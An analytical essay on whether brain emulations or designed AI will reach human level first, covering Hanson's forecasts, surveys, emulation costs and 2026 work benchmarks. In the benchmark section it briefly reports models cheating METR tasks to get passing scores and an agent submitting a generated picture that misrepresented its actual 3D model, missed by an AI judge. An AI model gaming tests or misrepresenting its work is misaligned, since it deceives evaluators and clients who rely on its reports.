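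Hanson used this argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who once shared a blog with him. Yudkowsky thought a single AI system might improve itself from unimpressive to dominant over a weekend. In 2019 Hanson called the idea that one team would suddenly invent general AI "pretty crazy", by which he meant unlikely enough that only a small minority of people should work on it.

Hanson treats impressive demonstrations in the same way. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he recalls that as a physics student in 1983 he read about dramatic new AI programs, concluded that machines were close to matching people, and left for Silicon Valley to work on them. He was wrong, and he says similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950. In 2019 he accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a large single advance, but no larger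 than others in 70 years of computer science. He said people who had worked in AI for a long time could list the simplifying assumptions that had made Go easier than most real jobs. He preferred to track how much the economy pays for AI compared with human labour, and he thought that share was tiny and rising very slowly.

Past disappointments are a fair reason for caution, but the same argument would have justified low expectations for every wave of AI, including whichever one finally succeeds. Hanson has been largely right about lumpiness. No laboratory has left the others far behind for long, and in Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)* (2026) he points to strong Chinese models, free for anyone to run, that threaten the income of the leading American companies. But small steps can be quick. If a larger and richer field took two months over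 each of the 100 discoveries instead of two years, it would finish in about 17 years without a single big jump. Critics who measure AI's progress by the growth of computing power expect something like this.

### How long ems would have before designed AI caught up

Some readers thought *The Age of Em* wasn't strange enough. Their most common objection was that designed AI would follow the first ems within hours, which would make the age of em too short to be worth a book.

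Hanson replied that economies grow mainly through innovation, so if AI keeps its present pace relative to other innovation, its progress should depend on how many times the economy doubles, however long that takes. If designed AI would need three centuries to reach human level with the economy doubling every 15 years, it needs 20 doublings. If emulations arrive when AI is halfway there, ten doublings remain. He expects an emulation economy to double about once a month, because its factories could make workers as well as machines, so designed AI would reach human level about ten months later.

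In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says ems would typically run at 1,000 times human speed, which works out to about 830 years of experience in ten months. His own estimate is at least ten centuries, because he expects ems to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling. In the same interview, he thought the whole era might last only a year or two by the human calendar.

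He then considered what might change AI's pace relative to everything else. Researchers could study and experiment on an em's circuits, but he compared this to learning to program by reading someone else's tangled machine code. He doubted that it would even double the pace, and if it did, five doublings would remain. Other effects would lengthen the era. Computer hardware was improving more slowly than before, and an em economy could grow by making more ems, without inventing anything. If half its growth came from copying, ten doublings' worth of innovation would take 20 doublings of the economy.

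In the strongest version of the objection, a million ems of the best AI researchers work on AI, each 100 times as productive as an average researcher and running at a million times human speed. If only 1,000 average researchers worked on AI before, the new team would do 100 billion times as much work, and three centuries of progress at the old rate would take a tenth of a second.

Hanson answered that research doesn't scale like this, because most innovation comes from people doing ordinary work rather than formal research, and copies of a star researcher might not do as well on a different problem. He also wrote that, where it has been measured, progress rises more like the square root of the number of researchers than in proportion to it, so 100 times as many researchers would make progress only ten times as fast. He added that if progress rose in proportion to research effort, countries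 that spend more on research should grow much faster, but studies find little sign of this.

The square root doesn't defeat the objection by itself. The square root of 100 billion is about 316,000, and at 316,000 times the old pace, three centuries of work take a little over eight hours, just as the objectors had said. Hanson's better reply is that an em that runs a million times as fast costs at least a million times as much, so the imagined team would cost at least as much as a trillion ems at human speed. An economy that began with a billion human-speed ems would have to double ten times to reach a trillion, even if all of them worked on AI.

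A fairer test lets the research effort grow with the economy. Suppose that when ems arrive, designed AI still needs 150 years of work at today's pace, and that research effort starts at today's level and doubles every month. If the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of effort, the work takes about 19 months, or about nine if investors first multiply the effort by 1,000. If it is proportional to effort itself, the work takes about ten months, or about five weeks with the same initial increase. All four times are far longer than a few hours, but if the work took only five weeks, the em era before designed AI would be very short.

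The square-root relationship also fits adding researchers better than speeding them up, because people added to a field often duplicate each other's work. A whole field that thinks 1,000 times faster could in principle do 150 years of thinking in 55 days, but it would then have to wait for its experiments. In trained AI, those are long runs on many chips, and the supply of chips would grow no faster than the factories that make them.

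Hanson's starting assumption, that designed AI will cover about a twentieth of the distance to human level each time the economy doubles, is much shakier than any of these details. The economy has not quite doubled since 2012, when he was impressed by a program whose descriptions of videos were true about a quarter of the time. Current models describe videos reliably and do many kinds of paid office work, so AI has covered far more than a twentieth of the remaining distance since then. If designed AI were only 15 years from human level at the old pace when ems arrived, his method implies that it would get there a month later, and it could also get there before ems arrive.

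### How sure Hanson has been

In the 2016 book, Hanson expected at least 30% of future situations to be "usefully informed" by his analysis if his main assumptions held, and at least 5% whether or not they did. In a post of 9 July 2019, which also appears in *Our Future*, he raised the second figure to an 80% chance that the book would be a useful guide, and offered to bet on it at even odds.

The increase came from Hanson's thinking about why some old technologies survive, not from any advance in brain scanning. Asphalt now carries nearly all the road traffic that gravel once did, but people still walk even though they have cars, and still build with wood even though they have steel. An old technology tends to last when its uses are varied and the new one isn't better at all of them. Mental work is extremely varied, so he concluded that brain software would keep a share of it for a long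 time, provided no single team suddenly invented general AI.

He had also written that the scenario would still be "pretty relevant" if ems earned only 10% of world income soon after they appeared. The 80% figure therefore allows for a world in which designed AI already does most mental work when ems arrive, which makes it a much weaker claim than that ems will come first. It would also have been difficult to bet on, because he left the minimum share of income and the number of doublings as unspecified variables, X and D.

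In September 2019, Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps several. He addressed which route would come first more directly in the piece that recalls his start in 1983, probably written around 2022, when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. He gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI of any kind and was "pretty sure" it wouldn't come within 30 years. He guessed that emulations were only "a bit more likely" than systems built on language models to come first, though he had already written a book premised on emulations coming first. In a 2023 post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he expected AI to transform the economy within a few centuries, "perhaps" as brain emulations and perhaps in "more alien forms".

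Hanson was still presenting the scenario in 2026, when he gave a talk that Foresight Institute lists as *The Age of EM*. In *This Time Is Always Different*, a blog post about designed AI from the middle of that year, he argues that AI systems are humanity's descendants, because their makers distil human behaviour and ideals from human writing, and he opposes a pause in developing them. When a reader took this as a sign that he now expected human-level AI sooner, Hanson answered that he had said nothing about timescales.

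He said more in the 2026 interview with Info-Tech Research Group. Emulation is "not obviously the first kind of AI we're going to get", he said, though he still gave it "a substantial chance" of being the first to reach human level. He thought that bursts of enthusiasm for AI had come about every 30 years and that the current one would probably not be the last. He had also come to fear that the age of em would arrive later than he had hoped, because he expects present-day civilisation to peak and decline before anyone can build emulations. Such a decline would also hold back designed AI, so it is no reason to expect emulations first.

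## The case that designed and trained AI comes first

Hanson forecasts that designed AI will take two to four centuries. He takes researchers' estimates of how far their subfields have come and assumes progress will continue at the same pace. His critics mostly dispute that assumption. If progress speeds up as more computing and money go into AI, human-level AI could be decades away or less. Emulation would then come first only if it arrived sooner than its own researchers expect.

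### Asking more researchers

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question. Each named a subfield and estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability the subfield had covered since they began working in it. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) extrapolates both sets of answers at a constant pace, counting the years from 2020.

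| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey, 2012–2017 | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. That seems to explain part of the gap, though the 142-year figure comes from just eight people. The 2016 survey also left out researchers outside machine learning, including those in subfields such as analogical reasoning, where Hanson's respondents had seen little progress.

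Newcomers may give shorter forecasts than veterans because they overrate recent successes, not yet having seen earlier ones lead nowhere. Or progress may have sped up, and veterans' forecasts are longer because they average in a slower pace that no longer applies and that newcomers never saw. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress was accelerating, as did four of the nine people who answered that question for Hanson.

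### What 372 more years of growth would mean

Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with the AI forecaster Carl Shulman, pointed out that expecting progress to continue at a constant pace assumes that the computing available for AI research will keep growing. That computing grew roughly a thousandfold over the 20 years in which Hanson's respondents typically saw 5 to 10% progress.

Xu and Shulman applied this to the largest training run, meaning the most computing that anyone uses to train a single model. They assumed that spending on it grows with the world economy, at 3.5% a year, and that the price of computing keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years. Over 372 years, to the nearest power of ten they used:

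- growth in spending: 1.035³⁷² ≈ 10⁵
- growth in computing per dollar: 10^(372/7.7) ≈ 10⁴⁸
- growth in the largest training run: 10⁵ × 10⁴⁸ = 10⁵³

They took the language model GPT-3, which used about 10²³ operations in training, as the frontier. The largest training run in 2393 would therefore use 10⁷⁶ operations. They left out the rising share of the economy that goes to AI, and including it would have made the figure larger.

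No computer on Earth could do this. Landauer's principle in physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At room temperature, all the sunlight that has ever reached the planet would supply enough energy for about 10⁵⁵ erasures. Evolution also needed far less computing. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of a book by Nick Bostrom, cites Bostrom's estimate that rerunning the evolution of nervous systems would take between 10³⁷ and 10⁴⁷ operations. The estimate covers only the neurons, not the world the animals lived in, but 10⁷⁶ is still at least 10²⁸ times as much. Since evolution did produce people, Xu and Shulman concluded that the extrapolation must be wrong and that progress must come faster in its later stages.

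They used a savings account to show how this can happen. Someone deposits $1 at 10% interest and wants $10 billion. After 217 years the account holds $1 billion, a tenth of the target. A saver who multiplies that time by ten will expect to wait 2,174 years in total, but the account reaches $10 billion after only 24 more years. It is more accurate to measure progress in tenfold increases. The saver needs ten of them and gets the first after 24 years, when the account holds $10, so multiplying that time by ten gives the right answer.

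Hanson didn't ask his respondents which kind of scale they had in mind, but Xu and Shulman thought animals might suggest an answer. A chimpanzee's brain is within a factor of ten of the size of a person's, and more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce people had passed before chimpanzees appeared. Yet few researchers would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as 90% of the way to human level, and very few employers would have any use for it. If people judge AI in the same way, their estimates of progress will stay low until shortly before it reaches human level.

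One possible reply is that computing power isn't the obstacle, because researchers with unlimited computing power might still not know what to program. Hanson would have trouble making this reply, because he has suggested that algorithms improve largely because better hardware lets researchers try more ideas, and he measures AI's progress in doublings of the economy instead of years. He did not respond to a draft that Xu sent him.

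A better reply is that computing will stop growing long before it reaches such levels. On Hanson's view, AI would then slow down too, which would give emulation more time. So the calculation shows that human-level AI can't need as much computing as his method implies, but it doesn't show when AI will reach human level. The same arithmetic gives about 10⁴³ operations for the 142-year forecast and about 10²⁸ for the 36-year one. Xu and Shulman found the 10⁴³ figure more arguable but still very high.

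### How the answers have aged

About ten years after Hanson began his survey, the AI researcher Paul Christiano checked how well its oldest answers had held up. Melanie Mitchell had put analogical reasoning 5% of the way to human level. Christiano gave an OpenAI language model ten of the letter puzzles used in Mitchell's work, and it got nine right. In the one it missed, a becomes ab, and the task is to change z in the same way. The model answered zb, but the intended answer was presumably zy, since z has no next letter and the pattern has to run backwards.

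Claire Cardie and Peter Norvig had said that language processing covered 20% of the distance in 20 years. Christiano thought it had covered far more than another 20% since, and found it hard to think of a written task at which models were still worse than people. He thought computer-assisted training had also moved much faster than Wendy Hall's figure of 1% in 20 years. Robotic grasping, which Aaron Dollar had put at under 1%, was harder to judge. Christiano guessed that it was near human level in computer simulations and had covered at least another tenth of the distance in the real world. He skipped knowledge representation because he didn't know what would count as progress.

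It was an informal check by someone who had disagreed with Hanson for years and who chose the measures himself, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. At a constant pace, language processing would have reached about 33% of human-level ability by 2026, and analogical reasoning less than 9%. By late 2026, language models write software and legal drafts that people pay for. Three language models also did most of the drafting of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report from the research organisation RAND, while human researchers gave directions, checked facts and revised. Dollar's answer has held up best, since robots still handle unfamiliar objects less reliably than people do.

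In that report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had moved earlier whichever method forecasters used. They define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing trends fall in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues warn that hardly any such forecasts have reached their target dates, so nobody can say which methods are reliable. In the large survey of AI researchers, the forecast for the full automation of labour is still 2116.

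### The shortage of money and people

Emulation researchers also give late dates. Max Schons, a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation* report, guesses that if researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion. He guesses that the first human emulation might then come by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could be ten times higher and the first human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that.

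These dates are well after the 2030s forecasts for AGI, but emulations could still come first if designed AI takes until 2116. However, the survey's 2116 estimate is already decades earlier than its estimate from a year before. The emulation in Schons's estimate would also be a generic brain that probably couldn't form lasting memories, which is very different from a copy of an experienced lawyer.

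The main reason to doubt that emulation will arrive ahead of schedule is that few people work on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate fewer than 500. Funding is also short. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years. That figure must rest on a narrow definition of basic neuroscience, because one American programme, the BRAIN Initiative, recently had $680 million a year. The programme's budget fell to $402 million in 2024 and by another $81 million in 2025, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review.

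*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) estimates that emulation gets low tens of millions of dollars a year while AI gets hundreds of billions, roughly 10,000 times as much. These are rough figures that djbinder, a user of the online forum LessWrong, produced for the memo with a lot of help from the language model Claude.

Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes an estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that a complete map of a mouse's neural connections could take 17 years. Taking the images would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. Even the lower figure for corrections would use up more than 230 years of emulation funding at $30 million a year. Better tracing software is quickly reducing the cost of corrections, and much of the improvement comes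 from trained AI.

The gap in funding is also likely to last. An unfinished emulation is useless, so its developers have nothing to sell until it is finished, whereas AI companies can sell each model and use the income, or the prospect of it, to pay for the next. If emulation suddenly looked close, investors could move a great deal of money into it, but djbinder argues that the field couldn't absorb $1 billion quickly, because new staff need years of training and new laboratories take years to build.

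In 2014, Bostrom was confident that emulation wouldn't arrive within about 15 years, because it needed several technologies that nobody had yet developed. He thought it unlikely that somebody would have the right idea for designed AI much sooner than that, but he couldn't rule it out.

### What people could build from half an emulation

Heavy spending on emulation might still produce designed AI first. A team trying to copy a brain will learn how parts of it work before it can copy the whole. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, expected such efforts to "spill over into neuromorphic AI", meaning AI that borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing its biology. If researchers worked out how the cortex learns, for example, they could write a learning program on the same principle and train it on data of their choice, without scanning a brain.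 Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI would probably arrive before even a crude emulation with a distorted, human-like mind.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* uses this to argue against funding the research. A project that solves between 5% and 95% of the problems would speed up AI without producing an emulation, and any project that makes progress is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

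Hanson's main reply, in *How Good 99% Brains?*, is that knowing most of a brain may be of little use. He compares the brain to a large software system, whose parts can be measured by how much memory and processing they use or by how many lines of code they contain. Brain volume is more like the first measure. The parts that are easiest to understand are probably large regions that repeat a simple operation many times, so the easiest quarter of the volume might correspond to 1% or less of the code. Researchers could then understand 99% of the volume and still be far from a mind that can do a job. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, likens the task to designing a new financial system using only the machine code of dozens of tangled old ones.

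He thinks a mind consists of a very large number of separate things it knows how to do, and he sums up this view as "Content matters more than architecture." People who expect brain-inspired AI to come first think instead that a fairly simple principle explains most of what a mind can do.

A reader of the post accepted that brains hold an enormous amount of content but suggested that a simple learning system could pick it up from raw data, without programmers or brain scanners supplying it. This is close to what happened with language models. Hanson was right that content matters, but raw data was a much easier source of it than a scanned brain.

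The spillover that Bostrom predicted has mattered less. Artificial neural networks took their basic idea from neurons, but recent advances in language models have drawn little on brain mapping. By djbinder's estimate, another $100 million for emulation research would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day. The argument about partial knowledge would become important again if progress in trained AI stalled and companies had to look to the brain for new ideas.

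Eliezer Yudkowsky made a broader argument from the history of engineering in a mailing-list exchange with Hanson. He wrote that people have usually learned how a natural ability works and then built something quite different that has it. Aircraft don't flap like birds, for example, and sonar doesn't reproduce a bat's biochemistry. He said he would be surprised if anyone could name three cases in which engineers first got a useful effect by copying biology at a low level without understanding why it worked. In 1880 nobody could have known when powered flight would arrive, but he thought people could have guessed that the first flying machine wouldn't copy a bird's muscles and tendons. He likewise expected a designed mind before an emulated one, whatever the date.

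In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a reply to Timothy B. Lee's criticism of emulation, Hanson argues that an emulation can ignore most of a cell's chemistry. His best counterexamples are artificial sense organs, and he notes that 200,000 people have artificial ears. He also argues that an emulation with small errors should be employable, since people on moderate doses of drugs can still do most jobs.

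Artificial ears show that a replacement can leave out most of the biology. But engineers built them after learning what the inner ear does, and the devices don't copy it cell by cell, so they fit Yudkowsky's pattern at least as well as Hanson's. The history of AI since then doesn't quite fit Yudkowsky's pattern. He expected engineers to understand intelligence before they built it, but training let the developers of language models build a working mind-like system without that understanding, which was supposed to be the special advantage of emulation.

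Few AI researchers have seen emulation as a likely route. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey that asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence and let people choose several. None of the respondents from the 100 most-cited AI authors chose whole brain emulation, but 46% of those from conferences on artificial general intelligence did. The most-cited authors built their careers on designed AI, so they may have underrated the alternative. People who attend conferences on artificial general intelligence tend to be more interested than most in unconventional routes.

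### How soon emulations would follow

If designed AI reaches human level first, it could also help build emulations. In the memo, djbinder supposes that AI makes all the purely mental work trivial, including designing experiments and tracing neurons through images. A human emulation would still take about a year or more, because the remaining work is physical work on tissue, and most steps have to wait for the one before.

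Researchers would first learn the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over time. They would grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine the results. Each batch takes one to three months to mature. Two batches, one to find the rules and one to check them, would take three to six months. If computer simulations couldn't replace most of the experiments, the work might take three or four batches and up to a year.

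They would then scan at least one mouse brain, run the model and compare its behaviour with that of living mice, which djbinder expects to take two to four months. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that failed to record some important molecule in a person's brain couldn't scan it again. It would want to discover such mistakes in mice first.

The human scan would take another two to four months. By djbinder's estimate, a year-long scan would need about 16,000 microscopes of a kind that exists only in small numbers, and a three-month scan would need about 64,000. Fixing, expanding and staining the tissue with chemicals would still take several weeks, however much equipment was available.

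The steps take between 7 and 20 months in total. The memo's best case is about six months, if everything works the first time and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment, but djbinder thinks more than 12 months is more realistic. djbinder guesses that even if the whole field spent $3 billion on early preparation over the 20 years before human-level AI, it would save only about three months.

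The least certain part is finding the rules, because nobody knows how many measurements that would take. A million might cost $100 million, while 100 million might cost $5–10 billion. Testing could also take longer than estimated in the memo. An employer who wanted evidence that an em stays sane and competent for a year would have to run it for a year of its own subjective time, which would take less calendar time for a fast em. On the other hand, a very capable AI might find a quicker way to scan a brain. According to the memo, this is doubtful because any method has to extract an enormous amount of detail from deep inside the tissue, and no known technique can do that in a living person.

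Hanson considers the opposite order and estimates that human-level designed AI would arrive ten months after the first ems. That is a similar lag, but his em economy grows so fast that ten months would be a whole era. Human-level AI could make an economy grow just as fast. If it did, by the time ems arrived a year later, AI systems would already be doing most of the work and would have had a year to improve.

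### Hanson's bet with Matthew Barnett

Hanson has a bet with Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, on which technology will come first. They will settle it when labour force participation in the United States falls below 10%, and Hanson wins if ems are then adding more to gross domestic product (GDP) than designed AI. Hanson could therefore lose even if somebody had run an em in a laboratory before AI reached human level.

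Labor force participation is now a little over 60%. It counts people looking for a job as well as those who have one, so machines could take most jobs without triggering the bet if people kept looking. Participation could also fall if governments paid people enough to stop working, though it would hardly fall below 10% unless machines were doing most of the work.

Measuring the contributions would be harder. National accounts don't separate the output of ems from that of other software, and the two would share chips and power stations and often work on the same projects. Prices could also distort the result, because GDP values work at what buyers pay for it. If designed AI did most of the work for almost nothing while a few ems charged high fees, the ems' measured contribution might be larger. The terms also leave open how to count a network that engineers designed but trained on recordings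 from a person's brain. Such a network may well come before a full emulation, and each man could claim it for his side.

Barnett posted a question about the bet, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, on the forecasting site Metaculus. As of about September 2024, the most recent figure available, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning. The exact number means little, because people have little reason to be careful about a question that may stay open for decades. Forecasters on the site gave Hanson a 1% chance of winning another bet, that GPT language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025.

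## How much human work trained AI can do now

By November 2026, the best language models could finish software tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. On complete freelance projects, the best published score was about 16%. People who disagree about how close designed AI is to doing most jobs often disagree about which of these figures to trust.

In both kinds of test, the model works as an agent. A surrounding program gives it tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and lets it choose each step until it decides it has finished.

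### Tasks graded by how long people take

METR, a nonprofit, measures how hard a task is by how long a skilled person needs to do it. For most of the tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with about five years' experience did the work as fast as they could, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate. Both refer to the time a person needs, and the agent itself is usually several times faster.

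Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data, with 95% confidence intervals for the 50% horizon:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
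| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

For Mythos Preview, the two horizons imply roughly this curve, where t is the human time in hours:

odds of success = (17.4 / t)^0.8

The agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 17.4 hours, an 80% chance at 3.1 hours and a 90% chance at about 1.1 hours. Extrapolating the formula gives 99% reliability only on tasks of three or four minutes. That figure is rough, because METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would take many more very short tasks to measure. But an employer who can't check an agent's work will get much less use from it than the 50% horizon suggests.

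This set has too few long tasks to measure newer models well, since only 5 of the 228 take people 16 hours or more. Some models also cheat by getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes a model whose horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when METR counted it as success. METR considered neither number reliable.

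*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a November update for which METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which covers that update, reports that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person a working week. It also says that the length of task the best models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that this length would be 24 hours at the end of the year and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would be more than about 40. By March she had already decided that she was too cautious, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

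The rate of growth is better established than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But a doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

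METR gives three reasons why a long time horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. The people it times are like new hires who know nothing about the project, so an experienced employee would be much faster. Nearly all the tasks are in software, machine learning or computer security. The tasks also come with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success.

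The November update included some work that takes judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged whether they could use the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. But models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year, so they are improving at this kind of work too, though METR can't yet say how fast.

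Figures from inside AI companies also show a gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with projections of METR's trend. The projected 80% horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's own figure. That would make OpenAI's figure about 12 minutes.

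The twelve-minute figure probably understates what the agents can do. If a fifth of the requests in a company are impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing file, no agent will reach 80% success at any task length. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. But missing files and unclear requests are part of ordinary work, and employees are expected to deal with them.

### Tests on real work products

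OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, covers far more occupations than METR's tasks. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as producing a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same field compare the AI's version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model won or tied just under half the comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

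These scores suggest that a model can produce most of the documents a professional produces, if somebody writes a clear request and supplies the files. They don't show whether it could work out what the client needed, notice that a file was out of date or defend the result in a meeting. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that tasks like these are so self-contained that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could take over a profession. A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losing documents are, and one disastrous contract could cost a law firm more than it saves on 20 good ones.

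In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they think the best models will matter most, such as chip design and trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This may rank expensive models better, but it is a worse guide to whether machines can do most jobs.

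Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find background information and use tools as an employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a list of requirements. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and found that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The test covers only one small office, but the staff know what good work there looks like, which outside graders often don't.

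### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index has the strictest standard of these tests. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale Labs collected 240 projects that clients had commissioned from freelancers, in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Decoder puts their combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and up to 24 hours. Human evaluators decide whether a paying client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

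When the index came out, the best agent had a pass rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (about 38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. The rise from the best earlier score took less than eight months. The extrapolation from Hanson's survey of researchers, which began in 2012, does not allow for a change that fast. Anthropic has since released stronger models than Fable 5, so 15.8% is probably out of date.

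In one failed project, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but up close, the prongs holding the stone were carelessly made. In another, a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude, misshapen 3D model with an attractive picture that was supposed to show the model but came from an image generator.

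An AI judge missed much of this. The Center for AI Safety built the judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched people's, then tried it on GPT-5.5. The judge passed 17.9% of the projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. Catching the fake picture required opening and inspecting the 3D file, and AI systems are still weak at using the software needed to do that.

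The index covers only work that a freelancer can do alone on a computer, and a large share of its projects are visual or audio. A firm that mostly needs contracts or code written would probably see a much higher success rate. A firm that needs someone to stay with a project for six months can learn little from the index, because every project in it ends with the first delivery.

### Why set tasks and whole projects give different scores

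GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83% of GDPval comparisons, yet its successor completed only 6.3% of the freelance projects. Compounding errors may explain the gap. If a project has ten parts and an agent gets each one right 83% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 16% of the time (0.83¹⁰). A client may reject a project with one bad part, even though the same work would score highly on a test that gives credit for each requirement.

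But if this were the main reason, agents should fail more often on longer projects. Their success rate on the Remote Labor Index instead stays flat or rises slightly as the human time increases. Current models can finish in minutes some work that takes a person many hours, such as writing code, but they fail at some short jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game. The type of skill required seems to matter more than the length of the project. Many of the freelance projects require an agent to look at an image, hear a recording or operate graphical software, and lacking one of these skills can make the agent fail a project that is otherwise easy.

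Training probably contributes too, since developers can't automatically test whether a client will like a bathroom. The gap should therefore close fastest where a computer can check the result. Meanwhile, a firm can get a good deal of work out of an agent by having employees write the requests and check the results.

Suppose ten people with AI could do most of the work of an office of 35 economists who advise a president. AI would take over parts of every job, such as gathering data and drafting memos, and the ten people would do the rest. This could happen even if AI couldn't do any one economist's whole job. Whether the other 25 lose their jobs depends on how much more economic advice a president would want if it were cheaper.

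### What has happened to jobs

If AI were already replacing many office workers, employment figures should show it. The clearest signs so far concern young workers. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford University used payroll records to compare workers of different ages within the same firms. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. In an August 2026 update, Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that employment trends in an occupation are correlated with the use of AI to automate tasks, but not with its use to help people do them. This correlation doesn't prove that AI caused the losses, since occupations that are easy to automate may differ in other ways, but we would expect to see it if AI had.

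Early-career workers made up 7.4% of employment in the Stanford sample in November 2022. Even if all of them had been in exposed occupations, a 13% fall would have removed less than 1% of the sample's jobs. So AI could be harming young programmers and customer service workers without a visible effect on total employment.

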